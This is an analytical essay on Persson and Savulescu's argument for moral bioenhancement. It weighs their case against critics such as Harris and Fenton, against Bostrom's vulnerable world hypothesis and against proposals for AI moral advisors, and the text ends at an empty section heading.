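# Ingmar Persson's case for moral enhancement in debates on existential risk and AI alignment

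## The argument that human morality is unfit for modern technology

The philosopher Ingmar Persson and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu argue that human moral psychology has fallen behind human technology. Evolution fitted people for life in small groups with simple tools, but they now control weapons and industries that can damage the whole planet. Persson and Savulescu conclude that humanity should look for ways to strengthen its moral motives, and that the search should include drugs, genetic change and brain intervention as well as schooling. They first made the case in a 2008 article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, expanded it into the book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), and have defended it in a dozen or so papers.

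Moral enhancement, in the broad sense, is any intervention meant to improve a person's moral motives, judgement or conduct, including education. Moral bioenhancement is moral enhancement by means of drugs, genetic change or intervention in the brain. Cognitive enhancement improves abilities such as memory and reasoning, but does not determine what people use them for.

In *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) define moral enhancement more narrowly, in terms of motives: it strengthens the disposition to try to do, for its own sake, what one thinks one ought to do. Learning to swim makes it easier to rescue a drowning person, but it makes nobody morally better, and neither does a threat of punishment that frightens people into behaving well. Persson and Savulescu trace the disposition to two attitudes, a sense of justice and altruism, which is concern for others' own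 sake that their lives go well. A treatment that reduced greed or increased courage would count as moral enhancement only in a wider sense, because it would merely make it easier to act on those two attitudes.

Persson and Savulescu most want to prevent what they call ultimate harm, which would make worthwhile life on Earth forever impossible. A nuclear superpower could already cause it, but nobody could do the opposite and guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever.

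### Why harming is easier than benefiting

The argument starts by comparing how easily people can kill with how easily they can save lives. Anyone who drives through a densely populated area could, on any day, kill a number of people by steering into a crowd. Hardly anyone could save as many on a given day, because many people would already have to be in danger and the rescuer would have to be in a position to help. Persson and Savulescu, in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2013), take this to illustrate a general truth about complex systems, and they compare a person's life to a house of cards. A living body works only while a great many conditions hold together, so losing one can stop it, whereas an improvement has to fit with nearly all the others.

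John Harris, a philosopher who favours cognitive enhancement but distrusts moral bioenhancement, called the claim "manifestly absurd". He pointed to a man who had averted a terrorist attack, and to vaccines, which can eradicate a disease. Persson and Savulescu answer that such rescues depend on rare circumstances, and that the campaign against smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, while a deliberate release of the virus could kill on a comparable scale much faster. Charity is a harder case for them, because they accept that most people in rich countries could save some 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to effective aid agencies. They reply that this opportunity depends on vast global inequality and on agencies that other people built, and that a fair comparison would imagine equally efficient "harm" agencies in a world without laws or security checks. The reply succeeds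 as a point about raw capacity, but in making it they also concede that institutions already restrain much of the capacity to harm, whatever people's motives.

They also argue, less convincingly, that a killer deprives the victim of all the good that the rest of her life would have held, while a rescuer cannot claim credit for all that good, because countless other conditions must also hold before the person rescued can enjoy it. Yet the same article defines benefiting someone as acting so that she becomes better off than she would have been without the act. By that definition, rescuing someone benefits her as much as killing her would harm her. Their case doesn't depend on this argument, since it requires only the claim that people have far more opportunities to do great harm than to do great good.

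Technology increases both our power to benefit and our power to harm, but the power to harm remains greater. Nuclear weapons give a few states the power to cause ultimate harm. Biological weapons could allow a small group or even one person to kill on a mass scale. For example, Australian scientists inadvertently made a strain of mousepox that killed almost every infected mouse, and the study appeared on the internet. The 2013 article lists nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and cyberterrorism alongside biological weapons as means by which perhaps millions of people will gain the power to destroy life on Earth this century, though it does not develop the case of AI. Once enough people have such means, a few malevolent or deranged people can endanger everyone else.

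Another danger arises without anyone intending harm, as a growing population with rising consumption uses up resources and changes the climate. Humanity cannot escape this danger by giving up advanced technology, because it needs that technology to provide billions of people with a decent life.

### Motives that evolved for small groups

For most of the roughly 150,000 years of human history, people could affect only their immediate surroundings. Natural selection favoured care for kin, who carry similar genes, and regular contact with other people also tends to create sympathy. Free-riders would have exploited indiscriminate generosity to strangers. Nobody feels a hundred times as much sympathy for a hundred sufferers as for one, although helping them may require a hundred times as much.

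Time distorts concern in a similar way. People feel great relief when a painful operation is postponed by a day, even though the delay hardly changes the chance that it will happen. They also feel responsible for an outcome roughly in proportion to their part in causing it, so each of the many people who together wear away a lawn by walking on it feels almost no responsibility for the damage. Persson and Savulescu see the same pattern in attitudes to climate change.

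These biases are familiar, but the two philosophers call the evolutionary explanation for them a reasonable hypothesis. They need it to support a further claim, that altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis, so biomedical treatment could in principle alter them. As evidence they cite correlations between identical twins and the finding that women are on average more altruistic than men. The sex difference is weak evidence. Niazi (2026), in *Therapeutic modulation of empathy*, reports that such differences in empathy are modest and depend on context, and upbringing might account for part of them. Even if a trait has a firm biological basis, there may be no safe drug that strengthens it.

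The next premise is that education and social reform improve motives too slowly. Persson and Savulescu argue that moral progress since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates has been small compared with technological progress, despite all the moral teaching since then. Many people endorse human equality only in words, and the killings in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s showed how quickly xenophobia can return.

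This premise has the thinnest support, and some of the contrary evidence comes from the same article. It cites Steven Pinker's estimate that the wars of the twentieth century would have killed two billion people, not 100 million, if they had killed the same proportion of people as the wars of a typical tribal society. If that is right, something other than biomedicine has already reduced violence a great deal. Persson and Savulescu respond that a single outbreak of violence might now wipe out all life. The dispute is then about how much moral progress is needed rather than how quickly it happens, and moral bioenhancement would also struggle to meet so high a standard.

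### How much they claim for biomedical means

The argument moves from these premises to a duty through the principle that whoever ought to achieve an end ought to use suitable means to it, provided the means are safe and not too burdensome. Where no such means exist, one may have a duty to try to develop them. For now, then, the argument is a case for research.

Persson and Savulescu make the case for biomedical moral enhancement more strongly in some texts than in others. The Oxford summary of their 2012 book says it is "likely that we need to explore" biomedical means. In their 2013 article, they doubt that cognitive means will be enough but accept that they might be, and they admit that biomedical techniques are not imminent and may come too late. *The Art of Misunderstanding Moral Bioenhancement* (2014) calls for biomedical means "should this turn out to be possible". By 2017 they describe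 their proposal as cautious. They acknowledge that morally imperfect people could misuse the techniques, that the techniques would not suffice without moral teaching and reform of laws and institutions, and that it is too early to tell whether safe and effective ones will ever exist. They do not rule out imposing them without consent, particularly on children.

Persson and Savulescu use their boldest and most recent wording in *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), where they write that moral enhancement, "including bioenhancement", is necessary to safeguard the future. Evidence that traditional methods have worked slowly is not enough to show this, because a claim of necessity has to rule out every other route, including better institutions and technical safeguards, and the premises above do not. "Likely to be necessary" is closer to what the argument can support, and even that depends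 heavily on the premise that moral progress is slow.

### Fenton and Harris on cognitive enhancement

The 2008 article warned that cognitive enhancement would speed up science and so produce deadlier weapons before morality could catch up. Fenton replied in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010) that a drug or genetic change that made people more just would itself require major scientific advances, which cognitive enhancement would probably hasten. Fenton called it "difficult, if not simply inconsistent" to accelerate moral enhancement while slowing the science it depends on.

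Fenton also thought that Persson and Savulescu had misjudged the stakes. They had likened scientific progress to a lottery that it would be "almost crazy" to enter, with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain. Fenton answered that the gains are small only for people who already live well, and that those who face disease, crop failure or a changing climate stand to gain a great deal. Fenton added that halting progress would also be dangerous, because humanity may need cleverer scientists and economists to survive climate change.

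In the 2013 article, which answers a similar complaint from Harris, Persson and Savulescu deny that they ever wanted to halt cognitive enhancement. They had called scientific progress worse "in one respect", not on balance. They argue that a halt would make little sense because moral bioenhancement is urgent and needs science, so it is better to pursue both kinds of enhancement and direct some of the research towards moral ends. Fenton had some basis for her reading, however, since she quotes their 2008 statement that "it will be bad for us that scientific knowledge continues to grow", which has no such qualification.

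Their answer removes the inconsistency but not the danger, because the same discoveries could help people who build weapons, and they don't show that the moral techniques would arrive first. Gordon and Ragonese argue in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2023) that holding back cognitive enhancement would threaten the development of moral enhancement too. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) questions whether the two aims can be separated. Persson and Savulescu's later work gives this doubt some support, since it leaves it to moral reasoning to decide what justice requires and which beings altruism should cover.

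Harris, who also fears for people's freedom to do wrong, holds that moral bioenhancement is redundant because better reasoning is enough. He offers racism as a prejudice that education can defeat without biological help. Persson and Savulescu agree that knowledge can weaken racism, but they doubt that it removes every xenophobic reaction. Their main reply uses Harris's own admission that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. More knowledge is unlikely to help someone who already knows what is right but fails to do it. This is a strong reply to the view that reasoning suffices, but it leaves open whether the missing motivation should come from a drug, a habit, a law or the company of other people.

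### What drugs and brain stimulation can do

The hormone oxytocin seemed promising at first because it promotes trust and bonding. Persson and Savulescu noted in 2017 that its effects seem to favour members of one's own group, which is the bias they want to overcome. Later evidence also suggests that its effect is small. Niazi reports a pooled effect on empathy of *d* = 0.24, where *d* is the difference between groups in standard deviations and values near 0.2 count as small. The confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.46, and corrections for publication bias shrink the estimate. Magnetic stimulation of the brain has a similarly small effect, about 0.18 to 0.20, and its effects on behaviour do not last. The drug MDMA has a much larger effect, about 0.91, but that figure measures benefits within psychotherapy for trauma, not altruism in ordinary life.

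Niazi reports an effect of 0.37 for mindfulness programmes of more than 24 hours. This comparison gives some reason to doubt that biomedicine is the quicker route, but it does not prove that training works better than drugs, because the intervals overlap and the review did not formally grade its evidence.

In a recent study of honesty, *Beyond attention*, Kappes, Cohn and colleagues (2026), including Savulescu, gave 151 healthy adults a single dose of methylphenidate (Ritalin), atomoxetine (another attention drug) or a placebo. Each person then rolled a die 25 times in private and reported the results, with £1 at stake on each roll. Honest players would have won about half the time. The placebo group reported wins on 61 per cent of rolls and the methylphenidate group on 53.7 per cent. The researchers estimate that methylphenidate reduced misreporting from 22 per cent of rolls to about 6 per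 cent. Atomoxetine made no significant difference.

One dose of methylphenidate made participants cheat less for an afternoon but had no significant effect on how much they gave to charity. Nobody had shown the effect on cheating before, so the researchers call for replication. They suggest that the drug may make people more willing to make the effort to live up to values they already hold. If so, a drug can narrow the gap between judgement and conduct that Harris and his critics both acknowledge. But people take methylphenidate to concentrate, which blurs the line between cognitive and moral enhancement.

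Brain stimulation has a weaker record. In *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026) passed a weak alternating current through the scalps of 44 people to synchronize activity in frontal and parietal regions while they divided money with strangers. Participants made altruistic choices 16 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent under sham stimulation. The difference was statistically significant, and the experiment is useful evidence about how the brain weighs other people's interests, but an increase of one percentage point during stimulation is much less than a change of character. *A Meta‐Analysis of the Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* (Denson, Choy and colleagues, 2025) combined 25 sham-controlled experiments that used direct current and found no overall effect on anger and aggression,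 though many of the experiments were too small to detect one.

None of these studies followed people for years or tested their concern for distant strangers and future generations, the concern Persson argues humanity lacks. Researchers have since turned to other candidates. In *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, Streicher, Register and colleagues (2025), again including Savulescu, plan a review of the ethical arguments about psychedelics. No drug or form of brain stimulation has yet reliably and lastingly improved moral motivation.

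### The reply to MacAskill

Persson and Savulescu's 2024 article applies the argument to longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. William MacAskill, who defends this view in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), is hopeful about the future. He observes that people sometimes do good things simply because they are good, but rarely do bad things simply because they are bad. Even atrocities usually serve some other end, such as power. He infers that the best possible future is much more likely than the worst, and that this gives some reason to expect the future to be good on balance.

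Persson and Savulescu accept MacAskill's point about motives, for which they also cite Persson's book *Morality from Compassion* (2021), but they deny that his optimism follows from it. They argue that comparing the two extremes leaves out everything in between, and that some less extreme bad future could be the most likely. A terrible future also does not require anyone to want it. People favour themselves and those close to them, and because harm is easy to cause, they will often injure others as a means to some smaller benefit or as a side effect of pursuing it. A government that used nuclear weapons to gain power or wealth would fit MacAskill's description of human motives.

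Unforeseen effects are also more likely to do harm than good, because there are more ways for things to go badly than well. The effects of advanced technology are especially hard to foresee, so people could bring about a terrible future by accident, whereas an excellent one would take deliberate effort. The damage tends to last, since death is permanent while a good life needs constant upkeep. The worst suffering is more intense than the greatest pleasure, which MacAskill himself accepts as a ground for pessimism.

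The reply shows that we can't infer a good future from good motives, but not that bad futures are more likely. Counting the ways things can go wrong would yield a probability only if people acted at random, but people notice damage, repair it and take precautions. Persson and Savulescu can answer that some catastrophes leave nobody to learn from them, which is true of ultimate harm but not of most errors. The risk of mistakes is also a weak argument for *moral* enhancement, since a kind person can be wrong about a reactor or a virus. The article points out that partiality encourages wishful thinking, but it also allows that cognitive enhancement may be necessary to help people predict the consequences of their actions.

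MacAskill's book also discusses value lock-in, an event after which one set of values persists for an extremely long time. If concern for the distant future were locked in, the outlook would improve. Persson and Savulescu think any lock-in is risky because it could preserve moral errors. If the dominant values of the eighteenth century had been locked in, slavery would still exist. Locking in tolerance, so that values can keep improving, would give intolerant movements an opportunity.

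Persson and Savulescu mainly doubt that longtermism could become a leading ideal across the world, which it would need to do to succeed. MacAskill concedes that an abstract ideal about people nobody will meet motivates less than problems close at hand, and says he took a long time to accept longtermism himself. Persson and Savulescu expect people with weaker moral motivation and less information to keep favouring their own circle and the near future unless moral enhancement changes them. This is a forecast, and the rejection of slavery shows that a demanding ideal can spread widely without biomedical help. But future generations cannot rebel or testify on their own behalf as enslaved people could, so the pessimism is better supported here than when it rests on the general claim that moral progress has been slow.

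## Moral enhancement and Bostrom's vulnerable world

Persson and Savulescu claim that other remedies cannot safeguard the future without moral enhancement. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) shares much of their worry about technology, but he expects policing and global governance to protect civilization far more reliably than better motives would.

### The hypothesis and its types

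Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been shades of grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, but once a ball is drawn, nobody can put it back. Humanity may have come close with nuclear weapons, which require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. If they had required only a piece of glass, some metal and a battery, any inventive science student could have built one, and Bostrom finds it plausible that hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city.

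The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines this condition by three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing what almost everyone condemns.
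- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is far lower than the one for ultimate harm. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

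The threats that worry Persson and Savulescu fit three of Bostrom's types of vulnerability. In Type-1, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will probably devastate civilization with it. Terrorism with weapons of mass destruction is an example, and Persson and Savulescu reason about it much as Bostrom does, arguing that even if only a tiny fraction of people want to cause such harm, a huge population is bound to include some of them. Conflict between states is Type-2a, in which powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so, for instance because whichever nuclear power strikes first will survive. Climate change has the structure of Type-2b, in which many people each gain from an act that does slight damage, and the damage adds up. Bostrom's own example is a hypothetical planet that warms by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.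 He adds a Type-0 for technologies with a hidden risk that even well-coordinated people would overlook, and better motives would do little to avert that danger.

Persson and Savulescu treat artificial intelligence as one more means of destruction that many people could come to hold, which makes it a Type-1 danger in Bostrom's terms. Bostrom, however, writes in a note that a race to build machine superintelligence could become a real case of Type-2a. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who would take greater risks. Good motives offer limited protection, because even a conscientious developer has a reason to go first if it distrusts its rivals. Bostrom also describes a "unilateralist's curse", in which many actors share the same goals but judge the evidence differently, so one of them is likely to take even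 a very unwise step.

### How much a change of motives would achieve

Moral enhancement aims to change the range of human motives, which is the third feature of the default condition. Bostrom considers it alongside policing, global governance and restrictions on technology, and his assessment of it depends on the type of vulnerability.

Bostrom is most pessimistic about Type-1 vulnerabilities. Where a single person could devastate civilization, shrinking the apocalyptic residual helps only if it reaches zero. Other technologies would take hundreds of attackers, but he calls that "still a very low bar". He suggests that halving the residual might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the next such technology will be. If it lets an average person kill at least a million people, it may be roughly as likely to let that person kill ten million, a hundred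 million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed could therefore fall anywhere within several orders of magnitude, each of which Bostrom treats as about equally likely.

A worked example illustrates this assumption, though it is not an estimate of the real risk. Let R be the number of people in the residual. Suppose that the number of attackers needed is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on up to some maximum M that is larger than R. Devastation follows if the number needed is no greater than R, which has the probability

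log R / log M.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. In a population of 8 billion, one in a million gives R = 8,000. Halving R to 4,000 lowers log R from 3.90 to 3.60, and the risk, which is proportional to log R, falls by about 8 per cent. A treatment that reformed 99 per cent of these people would leave 80 of them and about half the risk. Removing nine-tenths of the risk would require reducing R to two or three.

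The sum assumes that everyone in the residual can access the technology. Moral enhancement works much better while few people have access. If only 10,000 specialists could use a new technique, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of being a destroyer, there would be about a 1 per cent chance that the group contained one. Halving each person's chance would halve that risk. Bostrom agrees that changing who holds such power could help in the first years after a discovery, but he proposes doing so by screening job applicants more closely. American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens already have to vet their staff.

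Moral enhancement has better prospects against Type-2a vulnerabilities, because so few actors are involved. A first-strike advantage would be much less alarming between countries that regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do, and a more peaceable outlook in even a few powerful states could help a great deal. Persson and Savulescu, however, want to reach most of the population. In *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, a reply to their critic Jan Christoph Bublitz, they accept that enhancing a few influential people, such as a leading politician, probably wouldn't reform a society radically. But a few leaders might matter more than millions of citizens in preventing a nuclear war, provided that leaders on both sides changed, since a government that made only its own leaders more trusting could leave its country exposed.

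Bostrom illustrates Type-2b with an act open to almost everyone that saves each person a fraction X of annual income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half the world, which fits how little most people give to global charity. If moral enhancement doubled the gain that people would forgo, from 1 to 2 per cent of income, it would prevent disaster only where the gain fell between those two figures. Bostrom allows that people may sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to help others. But Persson and Savulescu themselves observe that people feel hardly any responsibility for a tiny share in a large harm, which counts against this hope.

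Persson and Savulescu could answer that they want a much larger change. Bublitz blames economic growth for the depletion of natural resources, and they reply that human psychology ultimately drives growth. They add that humanity would not now be running out of resources if most people had shared the ideals of Diogenes the Cynic, who is said to have lived in a barrel. That is probably true, but it shows how much human nature would have to change. A tax on the damaging act would reduce X for everyone without changing anyone's character.

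### Kinder citizens and stronger institutions

Bostrom concludes that changing people's preferences could be a "useful adjunct" to other measures but would offer "only very partial protection" unless human nature were re-engineered worldwide. He concedes in a note citing *Unfit for the Future* that if many people became slightly more benevolent, society might shift into a more cooperative equilibrium that would support stronger governance.

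Moral enhancement is more promising as a way to build public support for treaties than as a way to reform terrorists. Treaties on emissions or weapons inspections need voters who will make sacrifices for foreigners and later generations, and a small change across a whole electorate could change the outcome of a close decision. This role also fits Persson and Savulescu's view of society, which they compare to a machine that will improve if most of its cogs are improved.

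The concession doesn't establish that moral enhancement is necessary. Bostrom holds that extremely effective policing and global governance would together be enough to stabilize the world against most vulnerabilities. Moral enhancement would then matter because it might help create those institutions, but other things might too. He expects that the ruin of a few great cities would create strong public support for drastic measures, and he notes that the dominance of one superpower could in theory replace international agreement. Persson and Savulescu can fairly respond that waiting for cities to be ruined is a terrible plan. But Bostrom also warns that the institutions may have to exist before a vulnerability appears, and moral enhancement is a slow way to build them because nobody has yet developed a treatment.

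Greater benevolence might even make global governance harder. João Fabiano (2018), in *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that Savulescu supervised, argues that a drug that made individuals more cooperative could increase conflict between groups. Fabiano cites evolutionary models by Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis in which cooperation among unrelated people could evolve only together with hostility to outsiders. Kinder citizens might therefore back their own country more firmly in a dispute. Weakening group loyalty directly has its own drawback, because people who care little about groups tend to be individualists who pursue their own payoff.

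Fabiano adds that changes to moral motives may reinforce themselves and be hard to undo. In one of the thesis's examples, a man called Steve takes a pill to become less aggressive. The pill makes him hate violence more, so he wants another, and he eventually decides that no number of happy lives could justify the violence on Earth. Even one moderate dose could go wrong by making him less outraged at world poverty and unwilling to recover his anger.

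These are thought experiments, and existing drugs have such small effects that a runaway process seems remote. But Fabiano's warnings concern far more powerful treatments, the kind that would be needed to make much difference to Type-1 risk. Fabiano still considers such treatments extremely desirable, provided that virtue theory guides them towards a balance of traits, because they could also reduce many extreme risks, including nuclear war.

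### Surveillance and privacy

Bostrom's remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities is policing that can intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. He sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what the wearer is doing, and staff at monitoring stations review anything suspicious and can send the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

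Bostrom argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives one reason in favour of mass surveillance, but he leaves the overall balance open and does not recommend building such a system. He warns that it could protect a despotic regime from rebellion, and that people who felt everything was on the record might become "blandly conventional". Yet he takes seriously the idea of building the system in advance and holding it in reserve, since a vulnerability might emerge with only days or hours of warning.

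In *Unfit for the Future*, Persson and Savulescu attack a moral objection to surveillance by denying that there is any moral right to privacy. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller (2012) reads the book as holding that individual liberty needs to be curtailed, which he finds hard to accept. In *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy* (2022), Persson and Savulescu argue that acquiring information is not an action, because it consists in being caused to be in an internal state. They conclude that people can still have rights against particular means of gathering information and particular uses of it, but not against others simply coming to know something. They illustrate the point with God, who could know everything about everyone and yet be morally perfect. In *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, Björn Lundgren (2025) denies that a moral right to privacy conflicts with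 the existence of God.

This dispute makes little practical difference, because every real surveillance system uses some means and puts the results to some use. Persson and Savulescu also accept that the common good can justify legal rights to privacy, such as a right not to be followed around. In *Book review*, Kaj Sotala makes the more practical objection that privacy protects people with harmless but unpopular desires from discrimination, and that constant observation would make everyone more cautious. Bostrom acknowledges similar costs, but Sotala finds almost no discussion of them in *Unfit for the Future*.

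Surveillance would stop people from acting on their motives, while moral enhancement would change those motives. In the worked example above, enhancement couldn't replace surveillance, because half the risk would remain even with a 99 per cent success rate. It might be more useful for the officials who ran the surveillance system, since they would be a small group whose motives mattered a great deal.

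Haydn Belfield (2021) challenges the focus on lone attackers in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*. He argues that state militaries and large companies have caused most of the existential risk so far, through nuclear weapons, biological weapons and climate change, and that they will also pose the main danger from new biotechnology and AI. Mass surveillance of individuals would then bring too little benefit to justify it. The historical record supports Belfield, although lone attackers may have done less damage only because mass killing has been difficult, and Bostrom's hypothesis is about technologies that could make it easy. If Belfield is right, Persson and Savulescu's argument from the tiny malevolent fraction of people loses much of its importance. Moral enhancement would have to work on organizations instead, where fewer people hold the decisive power but would still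 face competitive pressure.

### Compulsory or voluntary enhancement

Reaching the most dangerous people raises the question of consent. Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2008 that safe moral enhancement should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water", because the people who most need it are the least likely to take it (quoted in Gibson 2020, *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*). Gibson finds that their later work moves away from this position. In their reply to Bublitz, they stress that some forms could be voluntary, such as help in keeping one's own resolutions. But terrorists are unlikely to volunteer, so the original reason for compulsion still applies to them.

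In *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks*, Torres (2017) argues that moral bioenhancement should be either compulsory or unavailable to the public, and warns that it could make some kinds of malicious agent more dangerous while making others less so. Persson and Savulescu define moral enhancement as strengthening the disposition to do what one thinks one ought to do, which suggests how this could happen. Someone who planned to kill for money might hold back, but someone who sincerely believed that humanity ought to end might become more determined. Persson and Savulescu could answer that they would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, which should weaken hatred, but that wouldn't necessarily stop a person who wanted to end life out of pity for those who suffer.

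Gibson looks for a way to avoid compulsion by comparing immoral behaviour to an infection. Vaccinating enough people protects the rest because the disease can no longer spread. If behaviour spreads in a similar way, voluntary enhancement above some threshold could improve even people who refuse it. The argument depends on an effective treatment and on agreement about what counts as morally good. Even then, it suits Type-2b problems, where the damage comes from widespread habits, much better than a Type-1 problem that a handful of holdouts could cause.

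Vojin Rakić and Milan Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, defend voluntary enhancement on different grounds. They agree with Bostrom that preventing existential risks seems to require strong global surveillance and coordination, but they fear this would lead to a totalitarian regime more stable than any in history, leaving humanity to choose between extinction and tyranny. As a third option, they propose voluntary moral enhancement, through education as well as biomedical means, to encourage a long-term perspective and respect for other people's liberty. They think compulsion would defeat the purpose because freedom is an essential part of being human and losing it would already be a kind of existential harm.

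In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) hold that protecting victims can justify limits on freedom, even those imposed by their imagined God Machine, which would block decisions to commit atrocities. A more serious difficulty for Rakić and Ćirković is that their proposal relies on volunteers. A society full of far-sighted volunteers might cut its emissions and keep its treaties, but some people in it would still want to release a virus. It would still need policing to stop them, though voluntary enhancement could make that policing less oppressive.

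In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković (2024) argues that the apocalyptic residual, the group of would-be destroyers, is not fixed and that totalitarianism helps to create it. Ye Wenjie is a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which growing surveillance radicalizes more people and so increases the danger it was meant to contain. He recommends deradicalization, resistance to totalitarian movements, and a map of possible technologies to identify the black balls before anyone draws them. Deradicalization counts as moral enhancement in the broad sense, but it needs no drugs or brain intervention.

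A novel is weak evidence of how many people repression turns into potential mass murderers, and Ćirković offers no estimate. On the assumption behind Bostrom's figures, doubling the residual from 8,000 to 16,000 would raise the risk by only about 8 per cent, so surveillance would have to radicalize people on a huge scale to outweigh the protection it gave. For the same reason, deradicalization would have to work on a huge scale to lower the risk much. Ćirković accepts that it might never reduce the residual to zero and values it for "buying a little time", a benefit missing from the worked example, which leaves out the timing of attacks. If one attacker were enough and attacks came independently, halving the number of would-be attackers would double the expected wait for the first attack. The extra time could matter if a defence were already in development.

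## Using AI to improve human moral judgement

No drug has yet reliably strengthened people's moral motives. Since 2015, Savulescu has also proposed AI systems that would help people make moral decisions, first with Hannah Maslen, then with Alberto Giubilini, and later with a larger group. He still studies drugs, so AI supplements his biomedical programme. Persson did not co-write any of the AI proposals. His joint work with Savulescu does include an imagined device, the God Machine, but it would alter people's intentions rather than advise them.

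### The artificial moral advisor

Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, propose a system that would monitor a person's physical state and surroundings, point out biases, and give prompts and advice. A manager who had slept badly, for example, might get a warning before deciding whom to dismiss. Critics often object that moral enhancement is hopeless because people cannot agree on what is right. Savulescu and Maslen answer that this disagreement may be a problem for some biomedical treatments, but that software can allow for it by adapting its advice to each user's own values.

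In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) work out the advisory part in more detail. They think people fall short of their own moral standards because they lack information, are biased, and fail to act on their moral judgements. An artificial moral advisor, an AI system that helps people make better moral decisions, would mainly address the lack of information and the bias.

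Its model is the "ideal observer" of the philosopher Roderick Firth. Firth's theory concerns the meaning of moral statements: to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for instance with approval. This observer

- knows every non-moral fact,
- can picture and use all these facts at once,
- favours no particular person or thing,
- is free from emotion,
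- judges consistently, and
- is otherwise a normal person.

No human being fits this description, which critics took as an objection to the theory. Giubilini and Savulescu think a machine could come closer. Their advisor would be unemotional and consistent, and it would favour nobody unless its user told it to. Since it could not know everything, it would use the user's values to decide which facts to collect. A vegetarian's advisor would check menus, while an environmentalist's would find out whether the contents of a particular bin really go to a recycling plant. The advisor would then tell users what they ought to do if they hold those values.

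Giubilini and Savulescu also start from the user's values out of respect for autonomy, but they reject ethical relativism. They would have experts install "moral filters" so that the advisor never recommended killing or stealing, even though either can occasionally be right. People who couldn't state their principles could answer questions about particular cases, and the software would work out rules from their answers. They could also choose a ready-made version, such as a Catholic one. Giubilini and Savulescu point out that the advisor stays outside the body, which avoids the objection that enhancement tampers with human nature, but they do not claim that it is preferable to biomedical enhancement.

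### Values that change

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) object in *Artificial Moral Advisors* that this design rests on a mistaken view of human psychology. It assumes that people have a stable set of values to enter at the start, but their priorities shift with experience, context and how a choice is described. Watching the video of George Floyd's murder might change a person's view of racial justice, but the advisor would keep using the old settings until the user updated them. Principles can also conflict, so a filter against racial discrimination could block a user who wants to favour minority-owned businesses.

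Liu and colleagues regard this flexibility as a valuable feature of moral thinking. It sometimes is, but not every shift in judgement deserves protection. For example, someone might give less to famine relief because the appeal was badly worded, rather than because they have discovered a new value.

Savulescu has since accepted much of the criticism. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), Giubilini, Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and colleagues concede that earlier proposals treated personal morality as static. They suggest taking a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and training it further on one person's writings, conversations and recorded behaviour. Their hypothetical system, iSAGE, would infer its user's values, explain its reasoning and give its level of confidence.

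In their example, a woman called Alex cares deeply about her family but takes a job with long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE would detect the growing gaps between visits from her calendar and email, and suggest video calls. It would also tell her that career success seemed to have overtaken family and loyalty among her priorities over the past year. Alex could then decide whether she wanted to become that kind of person.

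Nobody has tested iSAGE. Inferring people's values from their conduct is risky when their conduct is what needs to improve. A man who has given nothing to charity for ten years could prefer not to give, or he could regret his failure to do so. The designers want iSAGE to reveal gaps between ideals and behaviour, but it can do so only if he has expressed the ideal somewhere. They also worry that an environmentalist who learned how far she fell short might give up altogether. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025) recommends that a personalized advisor reason with its user, who would have to confront any mismatch between stated values, aspirations and behaviour.

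### Advising and questioning a donor

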